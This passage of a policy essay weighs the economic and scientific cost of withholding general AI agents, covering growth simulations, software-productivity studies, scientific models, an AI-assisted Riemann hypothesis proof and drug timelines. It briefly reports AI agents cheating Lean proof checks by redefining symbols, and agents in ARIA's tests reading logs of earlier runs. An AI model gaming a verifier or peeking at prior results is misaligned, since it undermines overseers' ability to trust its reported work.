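Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers each one equals. If agents double total labour, output rises by 57% before anyone builds more machines. Without agents, labour can grow only as fast as the population, whose growth Sytsma expects to slow from 0.7% to 0.5% a year.

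Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = λ × R × A<sup>0.45</sup>

R is the total research effort, and λ is a constant set so that technology grows by 0.9% in the first year. Because the exponent on A is below 1, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as technology advances. Each time A doubles, the gain falls by about a third. Tools make each human researcher more productive, so with tools R is the number of human researchers multiplied by a factor between 1.1 and 1.9. Agents do research on their own, so with agents R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents, with each agent counting as one or more people.

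The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. The price of hardware falls by 15% a year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also increases the number of agents that each unit can run. This is a simple way to represent agents helping to make more agents. By 2045, this effect multiplies the number of agents per unit by between 1.4 and 26.

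Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. The table gives the ranges Sytsma used for the uncertain ones, with the report's own rating of the evidence. Computing is measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

| Quantity | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that the economy invests | 20% to 30% | Well established |
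| Extra research from a person using tools | 10% to 90% | Weak |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weak |
| Workers that one agent equals | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers that one agent equals | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| First year in which agents can multiply | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
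| Elasticity of agent numbers to cheaper computing | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in the exponent 0.45 as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Some of the report's inputs are inconsistent. One passage gives the range for agent researchers as 1 to 10, which differs from the range elsewhere, and the report has computing hardware losing 10% of its value each year in one place and 15% in another.

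Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with its own random values from these ranges. In each, both economies start from the same position in 2025 and run to 2045. With tools, mean and median growth are both 2.0% a year, barely above the 1.8% the model gives for an economy without AI. By 2045, the economy with tools is only 3% larger than the one without AI. With agents, mean growth is 5.8% and median growth is 4.6%. By 2045, the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the economy with tools. The mean difference in growth, 3.8 percentage points a year, is well inside the range of published forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution to yearly growth over the next decade that ran from 0.1% to 30%.

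In about 2% of simulations, the economy with only tools grows slightly faster than the one with agents, because agents are inefficient and computing is scarce. This is partly a result of how the equations are written, since human researchers in them lose the benefit of tools once agents exist, when in reality they could use both.

### Partial adoption, delay and the price of safety

The simulations suggest that agents make little difference to growth until they do most of the research. When they make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improves only marginally. When they make up 90% or more, their growth advantage by 2045 is far larger, but Sytsma variously gives it as over 15, at least 25 and over 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this threshold to the growing difficulty of research, which only a very large number of agents can overcome, and suggests that partial adoption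 may bring only a fraction of the benefit.

The threshold is weaker evidence against partial adoption than it looks. If one agent does as much research as one person, a 50% share of agents doubles the research effort, a 90% share multiplies it by 10 and a 99% share by 100. Growth is therefore bound to rise steeply as the share approaches 100%. Also, the share in the simulations is high because agents happen to be cheap and productive, not because anyone chose it, and cheap, productive agents would also make those economies grow fast. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if a leader chose to stop at 50%.

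Sytsma also estimated the value of agents beginning to multiply one year earlier. In the median simulation, it is about 60% of one year's GDP, after discounting future income by 8% a year. The value is below 20% of GDP in 5% of simulations and above 380% in another 5%. Because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, the estimate includes growth that would have happened without agents. The same calculation gives a benefit of about 20% of GDP for an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year without any agents, so perhaps a third of the median estimate has nothing to do with them.

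For supporters of withholding, the most useful estimate is how large the other benefits of doing without agents must be to make up for the lost output. Through 2045, those benefits would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner who cares little about risk, and 1.2 times to a very cautious one. The cautious planner needs less because much of the expected gain from agents comes from a few simulations with very large gains, which that planner gives less weight. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

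If a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of GDP, these figures imply that withholding agents would be worthwhile when it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, or 2.4 to 7.7 points over the longer period. Many people who worry about general agents put the danger higher than that. Sytsma calls the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, even though the model assumes agents are safe and leaves out most of the difficulties of introducing them. The calculation also assumes a planner who counts harm to everyone, which a company deciding whether to build agents may not do.

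### How far to trust the difference

The average ratio of 3.6 is a poor guide to a typical simulation. After 20 years, an economy that grows at the median rate with agents is 2.46 times its original size, and one that grows at the median rate with tools is 1.49 times, a ratio of only about 1.65. The mean growth rates give a ratio of only 2.1. The average of the simulated ratios is higher because a few simulations have explosive growth, and in some of them the economy with agents ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the one with tools. A single simulation with a ratio of 1,000 would add one point to the average of 1,000 simulations.

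The explosive cases may still deserve weight, since some researchers expect agents to produce such growth. But how often these cases occur depends on ranges that Sytsma chose mostly without direct evidence. An average of 3.6 is less useful to a leader planning for the next 20 years than the two possibilities given separately: a typical gain of about two thirds and a small chance of a gain too large to plan for.

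The model also understates what tools can do. In its production function for tools, AI can raise output only by speeding up research, so GDP doesn't rise when a nurse or an accountant gets more done with AI. Yet the report bases its range for the boost to researchers on evidence that AI raises productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations.

If direct gains added one percentage point to yearly growth, the economy with tools would grow at 3.0% a year and be 1.81 times its original size by 2045. The median ratio would fall from 1.65 to about 1.36. With the same amount of capital, tools would have to make the average worker about 35% more productive by 2045. That is a large gain for a whole economy, but far below the fivefold gain in the review example.

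The tools in Sytsma's model are also more limited than the strategy requires. They never replace a worker, but a leader that withheld general agents could still sell driverless cars and factory robots. A fairer comparison would be between two economies with equally capable AI and no limits on narrow automation, where only one has general agents. The gap between them would probably be smaller than in the model.

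The model also makes some assumptions about agents that are too generous. It assumes that they can replace people perfectly, and that an economy can put billions of them to work without strikes, unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be significantly lower if agents needed people to work alongside them, and that studies of current AI suggest they would. The model has no separate limit on electricity. It treats the advanced economies as one country, so it cannot show what happens when one state adopts agents and another refuses.

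However, the report's assumption about how many agents a unit of computing can run, which affects the results most, is surprisingly unfavourable to agents. The report starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An agent that needed the same amount of computation and worked human hours would use about a quarter of a petaflop-day each day, so one petaflop-day could run about four agents for a day. The top of the report's range is 0.01 agents. The ranges are meant to allow for shortages of energy and equipment, which may explain part of this 400-fold difference, and the figure for the brain is itself very uncertain. But if agents need no more computation than people, the model could greatly underestimate how many could run.

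### What programmers have produced so far

Software is the best place to compare such models with experience, because AI tools have spread further there than in most other work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double output within a year. They followed 802 developers and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are adopted. The company did not limit what developers could spend on AI.

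Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that increase may have had other causes. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, He et al. estimated that AI had made them about 1.5 times as productive. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as people used it more. The gain was smaller in older software, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

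The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The company relaxed the human approval step so that it would not hold back output.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much code output a strict approval step would have prevented. If reviewers could not have done more than they did, the growth in pull requests would have been limited to about 2.4-fold by keeping human review at 89%, or about 1.7-fold by keeping written comments at 39%. Under the written-comment standard, the company would have given up nearly half of its final code output.

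The company's losses from relaxing review are less clear. The share of changes it later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss problems that appear slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

More code does not always mean more software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs programs while the developer watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent works on a task alone and submits the finished changes for review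 as a pull request. The table gives the increase in weekly output about six months after developers adopted each tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version that developers publish for others to use.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Supervised agent | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
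| Autonomous agent | 658% | 34% | 72% | Not measured |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to choose, check and combine what the AI has written. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate 0.25 between AI-written material and human effort at the next stage, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for a person's time. Under their formula, if code initially accounts for a share θ of the next stage's output, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply that output by at most

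(1 − θ)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Unlimited code raises output by only 26% when θ is 0.5, and by 115% when θ is 0.9. This limit resembles Amdahl's law, but it concerns how much people can produce rather than how quickly they can finish one job.

The shortage may continue after release. Developers have added more new apps to several large online stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. An agent that wrote the code faster would not solve either problem.

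The study's 30% increase in releases covers only autocomplete and supervised agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect for autonomous agents because those agents could not release software themselves. The usual summary, that a 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases, therefore understates what agents might contribute.

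The economic loss depends on which of these tools a leader withholds. Autocomplete is clearly a bounded system, and the strategy exists to prevent autonomous coding agents, but supervised agents could be treated either way. If the leader withheld them too, its customers would lose two thirds of the measured gain in releases. If it allowed them, on the grounds that a developer approves each change, customers would lose only whatever autonomous agents add. In that case the software industry seems to lose fairly little, provided that developers really do supervise. The experience of the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that many would gradually stop supervising.

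Both studies also describe weaker agents than those on sale now. The company's data end in April 2026, and the GitHub study covers people who adopted agents by December 2025. If METR's doubling time is right, the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about twice since April. Among the first users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply after a better model came out in November 2025. Future agents might also take over reviewing, testing and releasing software, stages where human work now limits output. Eastwood reports that the researchers expect AI to ease these limits as it improves.

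### What buyers spend on agents

Spending is another measure of the marginal gain from agents, because buyers should pay more for agents only if they expect more from them. The ideal figure would be the share of AI companies' revenue that comes from agents rather than from assistants that only answer questions. A narrower figure comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If AI caused the whole increase in output, each additional pull request cost about $45, probably less than an hour of a developer's pay.

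The figure leaves out the time people spent directing the agent and reviewing its work. It also comes from a company that had told its staff to use AI and did not limit their budgets, so some of the spending may have been waste. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Still, within nine months the company was willing to pay 20 times as much for an agent, and by February 2026 it had dropped its earlier coding tool, Cursor, so a seller of bounded systems would have struggled to keep its business.

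Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Cursor, which found that weekly messages to its agent rose 44% after new models appeared in late 2025, mainly for more complex tasks. But programmers are unusual customers because they can often test an agent's work by running it, and mistakes are usually easy to undo. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of how much a hospital or a law firm would pay to remove a person from its decisions.

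### When organisations are the limit

Outside software, the slowest part of a process may be an institution rather than an individual reviewer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on advances in AI capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years.

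Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Two of them had already compared it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, uses the same comparison to suggest that AI may take time to affect the economy, as those technologies did.

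A slow start would greatly reduce the growth estimates. Suppose that agents raise growth from 2.0% to 4.6%, but only from 2035, because organisations need ten years to change how they work. In 2045, the economy with agents would then be 1.29 times as large as the economy with tools, instead of 1.65 times. A slow start could reduce the agents' advantage even more in Sytsma's simulations, where most of it comes late in the 20 years.

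The argument also bears on whether agents can replace people as completely as the RAND model assumes. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers in AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If this gap lasts, people will still be needed for the open-ended parts of most jobs, and agents will be worth less than the model implies. But agents have been improving quickly, and one set of rejected papers cannot show how long people will be needed.

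Slow institutions do not necessarily favour bounded systems. Some organisations might find it easier to hand a whole task to an agent than to redesign their work around a tool that needs constant human attention. Companies founded around agents would have no old procedures to change, and could take customers from older companies that do. Governments may also speed up slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. Such reforms would make both bounded systems and agents more valuable, but they would also remove one reason agents have so far made less difference than they could.

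Slow change therefore makes delaying agents cheaper than giving them up for good. At the median growth rates, and with no delay in adoption, an economy without agents would be about 12% smaller than one with them after five years, 40% smaller after 20 years and 63% smaller after 40 years. If organisations needed most of the first decade to adapt, a leader that waited five years would lose very little and could spend that time helping customers reorganise around bounded systems.

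## Getting scientific results without general agents

Supporters of bounded systems make some of their largest promises about science. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that humanity might lose "surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, because scientists with powerful tools could make most of the discoveries themselves. Nuclear physics already has nuclear physicists, he writes, and medical researchers want better tools and would use them well. He concedes that the cure for all diseases would come later, and calls this "a real cost". The delay would vary by field, because an agent can save little time where experiments and clinical trials take up most of it, but could save a great deal where all the work happens on a computer.

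### Proteins, weather and genomes

Predicting protein structure is the best-known success of a narrow model. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, which it compares with related sequences from other species. The comparison helps because positions that tend to change together during evolution are often neighbours in the folded protein. The model also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists know where to be careful. Manyika (2026), introducing an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, counts more than 200 million predicted structures and 3.3 million users.

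Protein design works in the opposite direction. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers, starts from a desired function, such as binding to a virus. One model generates a suitable shape, another generates a sequence that should fold into it, and a structure predictor checks whether it does. Researchers then order the DNA, grow the protein in cells and measure whether it binds. This is a composite system in which people choose the goal and run the test.

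General models mostly call these specialized systems instead of competing with them. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a software bundle that connects agents to more than 30 biological databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database, and cuts some analyses from hours to minutes. The time saved is useful, but it makes little difference to a laboratory that waits three weeks for a protein to arrive.

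Weather models learn from decades of records of the atmosphere. Given the atmosphere's present state, a model typically predicts its state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input, so a 60-day forecast takes 240 steps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), FourCastNet 3 completes a forecast of that length in under four minutes on a single chip, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 produces hundreds of possible forecasts in under a minute. If a storm hits a city in 30 out of 200 forecasts, a forecaster can put the chance at about 15%.

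These figures measure only speed, and average accuracy can hide poor performance on extreme events. Still, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses AI models in its daily work. People maintain the satellites and weather balloons, issue the warnings and decide whom to evacuate. General agents have shown no comparable skill. In one 2025 test, they correctly answered only 33% of 140 questions about satellite observations, and their code failed 58% of the time. Newer agents would surely do better, but an agent asked for a forecast would still do best to run the narrow model.

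In genomics, Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a model with 200 million parameters (weights), outperformed one with 40 billion. The larger model is presumably Evo 2, which also learned from DNA, so the result shows that a small specialist can beat a large one but is limited evidence that narrow models beat general ones. By contrast, a physics model called GPhyT, which learned from many kinds of simulation, performed up to 29 times better than models specialised in one kind. The best scientific model may therefore need to cover a whole science, which the strategy would allow. Genomics most lacks data on how cells respond when someone changes them, and only laboratories can supply it.

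Most of these models come from universities and governments, so a leading developer could withhold its agents without cutting off the supply of these models. But each model is useful to few people. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks an audience of researchers whether AlphaFold would help with their projects, and few raise their hands. When Xu offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% say yes, according to ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*.

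A general predictor could do part of that student's job. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. People naturally ask a chat product for things that suit a chat, so these figures don't measure what scientists would hand to an agent, but they do show a large demand for a system that only answers.

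### From Olympiad provers to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the strongest case against relying on narrow models. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, which it had learned to do by reinforcement learning on a vast number of practice problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and one solution took three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

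A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. Stanford HAI noted the jump from silver to gold but judged that major open problems, such as Paul Erdős's long-standing conjectures, were still well beyond AI.

That judgement lasted a few months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, a general model. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it contains 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. Claude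 did the work that developers had built specialised provers to do, and also contributed ideas.

Developers might have reached the same point with a model trained only on mathematics. Nobody has shown that they couldn't, though general training may supply skills that training on mathematics alone would miss. But the leading companies put their effort into general models, so a leader that wanted a narrow prover this good would have to build one without knowing whether it would work.

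### How much of the proof needed an agent

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account, which partly shows how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he saw that two quite different ideas from a simplified problem might work together, and guided Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he says, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

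Alpöge gives an example involving a method due to Sergei Stepanov, which mathematicians can use to prove a relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each solution. If the polynomial has degree *d* and vanishes *m* times at each solution, there can be at most *d/m* solutions, so a higher *m* gives a tighter bound. Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to tell how many times it vanishes, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. The new proof imitates repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for the first million numbers.

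That suggestion is a short answer to a question, so a person questioning a good enough predictor could have received it. Alpöge reports tens of such contributions, but the finished proof does not show how many came as answers and how many came out of long stretches of work that Claude did alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without such an exceptional mathematician to guide it. If so, the proof is evidence for people working with AI and against full autonomy, though Claude was still an AI that could act.

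Writing the Lean code takes repeated attempts, because whenever Lean rejects a piece, the writer has to read the error and try again. If a person had carried the text between a predictor and Lean in pieces of 500 lines, with five attempts per piece and five minutes per attempt, the 34,000 pieces would have taken about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, which would also shorten the copying, but nobody knew a shorter version at the time.

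A scaffold can do the copying. The result would be a limited kind of agent that could only edit a file and run a proof checker. People would need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, rather than all 17 million lines. They would need to check the definitions because the DeepMind agents that cheated in Lean did so partly by changing what the symbols meant. A leader could sell such a system and still withhold general agents, provided it accepts a general model inside a tightly sealed loop. It remains doubtful whether a predictor would be enough, since Claude's developers trained it to carry out long tasks, and a model without that training might not have had the ideas.

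A proof also creates further work, which takes longer than finding the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, which means explaining them, checking them and finding better ones. Tools that answer questions suit this work well, and no deadline forces anyone to use an agent for it.

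### Where research slows down

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the result. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, examined how AI is changing research in general. It combines 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists use specialised models about as often as they use coding assistants. They use language models for analysis, code and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field, with little overlap. This supports Aguirre's picture of experts using many different tools.

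On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

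An agent that proposes ideas adds less as a laboratory's backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and 4% of them work, producing two discoveries. An agent that proposes 1,000 more ideas does not increase that number if the laboratory picks from them at random. A system that ranks the ideas well enough to raise the success rate to 8% doubles the number of discoveries, and a predictor can do this ranking. To test more ideas, the laboratory needs robots or more staff. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that real-world automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

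Agents could make a much larger difference in research that needs no laboratory. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Hermle, Jones and colleagues, analysed 207,000 research sessions and built scenarios of how much AI could speed up each field. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and rise up to 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical.

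The researchers present these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. If the limit works as in Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling means that about 6% of the work would still depend on something AI can't do. In a field where half the work is physical, the ceiling would be twofold. Agents could therefore add a great deal in computer science and little in much of biology. Even the present doubling relies partly on an agent, Claude Code. This is a problem for a leader that withholds agents, because computer science includes AI research, where a rival with agents would gain most.

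People also still choose most of the questions worth asking. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a physicist's project to find uses across the sciences for a set of exact calculations. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists in those fields steered the work.

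### Tests of AI scientists

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, tested whether AI can run the whole research cycle. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, in which copies of a general model have different roles. One uses a simulated world's instruments to explore it. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses among them, and a fourth carries out the choice. They repeat these steps until the third concludes that they have found all the simulated world's laws, or 24 hours have passed.

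ARIA built five worlds, each with about five laws that do not hold on Earth, so a model could not recall them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of causes and effects, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world. Scores had risen considerably within six months. The scores are somewhat generous because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws, so a system could gain by submitting extra guesses.

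A second test asked Albert to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material while paying for every experiment. ARIA ran several versions of the test, 50 times each. Letting the system write its own programs or keep notes on strategy brought surprisingly little benefit and sometimes led to long debugging sessions. At least with these models, extra freedom to act does not always produce better science. In early runs, agents looked through the logs of previous attempts when they could, so ARIA had to seal the runs off from each other.

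ARIA did not compare Albert with a scientist querying the same models, which is the comparison a leader would most want. The simulated instruments also return results immediately, which favours a system that never waits for a person. If a real experiment takes a day and a scientist needs ten minutes to approve the next one, approval adds less than 1% to the time.

Stanford HAI collected worse results for agents. On PaperArena, a test of answering research questions, the best agent scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. Agents scored below 20% at replicating whole astrophysics papers and about 17% at real bioinformatics analyses. The bioinformatics figure comes from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaders should not take any of these scores as assurance that agents will stay poor at research. The same report's claim about open mathematical problems proved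 wrong within the year.

### A drug programme with and without agents

Drug development combines all these kinds of work. The table follows one successful drug through a programme that would take 13.5 years without AI. The durations are illustrative round numbers, but real programmes commonly take 10 to 15 years. "Bounded" means narrow models and a general predictor that answers people's questions. "Agents" adds general agents to these.

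| Stage | No AI (months) | Bounded (months) | Agents (months) | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | 18 | 12 | 6 | Reading and data analysis, where agents help most |
| Designing a molecule | 30 | 15 | 13 | Narrow models, then making and testing each batch |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 18 | 17 | 16 | Biology |
| Trial plans and applications | 12 | 8 | 4 | Documents, where agents help |
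| Trials in people | 72 | 70 | 68 | Recruiting patients and waiting for results |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 12 | 12 | The regulator |
| Total | 162 | 134 | 119 | |

On these numbers, bounded systems save 28 months and agents save another 15. Withholding agents would delay the drug by those 15 months, and the leader would keep about two thirds of the time AI could save.

An agent adds little at the design stage. Suppose chemists need four weeks to make and test a batch of molecules, and two days to study the results and choose the next batch with the help of a narrow model. Fifteen rounds take about 15 months. An agent that chooses each batch within an hour saves one month over the 15 rounds, and another month if its better choices make one round unnecessary.

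Agents are more useful at the start. Stuff describes two systems, Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Each is a team of specialised agents under a supervisor, and both are meant to work with a scientist. In Co-Scientist, one agent criticises hypotheses as a reviewer would, and others debate them in tournaments. Researchers have confirmed some of its proposals by experiment in three areas of biomedicine. A person could run the same debate more slowly by questioning a predictor, so part of the six months that agents save at this stage depends on how many people a company is willing to hire.

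Two assumptions could make the estimate far too low. The first is that trials will stay as long as they are now. If agents halved the trials, the programme would take 85 months, and the delay from withholding agents would grow from 15 months to 49. But shorter trials would probably require better simulations of the body, which are narrow models, and regulators who accept those simulations. If bounded systems could also halve the trials, the delay would be 14 months.

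The second assumption is that the drug works. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, so most of the money and time is spent on drugs that fail. If bounded systems raised that share to 15% and agents raised it to 20%, agents would yield a third more medicines from the same trials. That gain could matter more than any months saved. It depends on whether agents understand disease better than predictors do, and the evidence on that is as thin in medicine as in other fields.

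### The cost of later cures

Delaying a drug that would save 100,000 people a year by 15 months means 125,000 deaths. If medicines developed with AI would one day save 5 million of the roughly 60 million people who now die each year, and withholding agents delayed them all by 15 months, about 6 million more people would die.

Aguirre replies that if general agents have some great benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can still have it later, once it knows how to build them safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. He adds that cures are of little use to a society that AI has thrown into war or collapse. The arithmetic favors withholding agents if the delay is short. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by only 0.08 percentage points, even without counting anyone born later.

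The case for withholding agents weakens the longer the wait lasts. If agents would find cures that bounded systems never could, and these cures would save another 5 million people a year, withholding agents for 30 years would lead to 150 million preventable deaths. The threshold would then rise to about 1.8 percentage points. Aguirre writes that if humanity waits, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", but at current rates more than a billion people will die in the next 20 years, and they would miss those rewards if the wait lasted that long.

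The reply also assumes that nobody else builds the agents in the meantime. If a rival does, the leader has not removed the danger, and its own patients may buy the rival's medicines. A government that withheld agents could shorten the delay by funding automated laboratories, data on how cells respond to drugs, and faster recruitment for trials. These would speed up the stages that slow research whether people or agents propose the ideas. In the drug programme, making the trials 15 months shorter by any of these means would cancel the whole delay.

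## Defending against attackers who use agents

A leader that withholds general agents will still face attackers who have them, since criminals can download models that other developers publish and hostile states can build their own. Supporters of the strategy mostly answer that a defender can harden its computers and institutions in advance without using an agent. This is convincing for many threats, but some attacks move too fast for a defender who has to wait for a person at every step.

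### What supporters would build

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants the United States to launch an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure AI instead of a "Manhattan project" to reach AGI first. Engineers would put security mechanisms into AI chips and build the infrastructure to manage large amounts of computation. Researchers would develop formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check what a program does. A national effort would use AI tools to rewrite existing software so that people can prove it is secure. Government science agencies would also fund research that uses AI.

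Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a less centralised defence in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, where "differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He includes physical, biological and computer defence, as well as tools that help people judge what is true. He doesn't want to rely on a central protector, which may be wrong or dangerous, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. For now, he wants developers to build "AI-as-tools" rather than highly autonomous agents.

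The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody can rebuild the world's defences in time. His first answer is legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly signatures from three international bodies. He concedes that safety rules usually exempt militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

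IFP, an American think tank, adds that such hardware could let users prove they have not misused AI without revealing their other data. None of this hardware work needs an agent. But chip controls mainly limit which agents exist, and a hospital under attack from an existing agent needs better software.

### Proving that software is secure

To verify a program, engineers write down what it must or must not do, for example that no input can make it reveal a password. They then write a proof that this holds for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. Testing cannot cover every input, because even a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> of them. Verification is attractive as a defense against agents because searching faster does not help an attacker find a flaw that the proof has ruled out.

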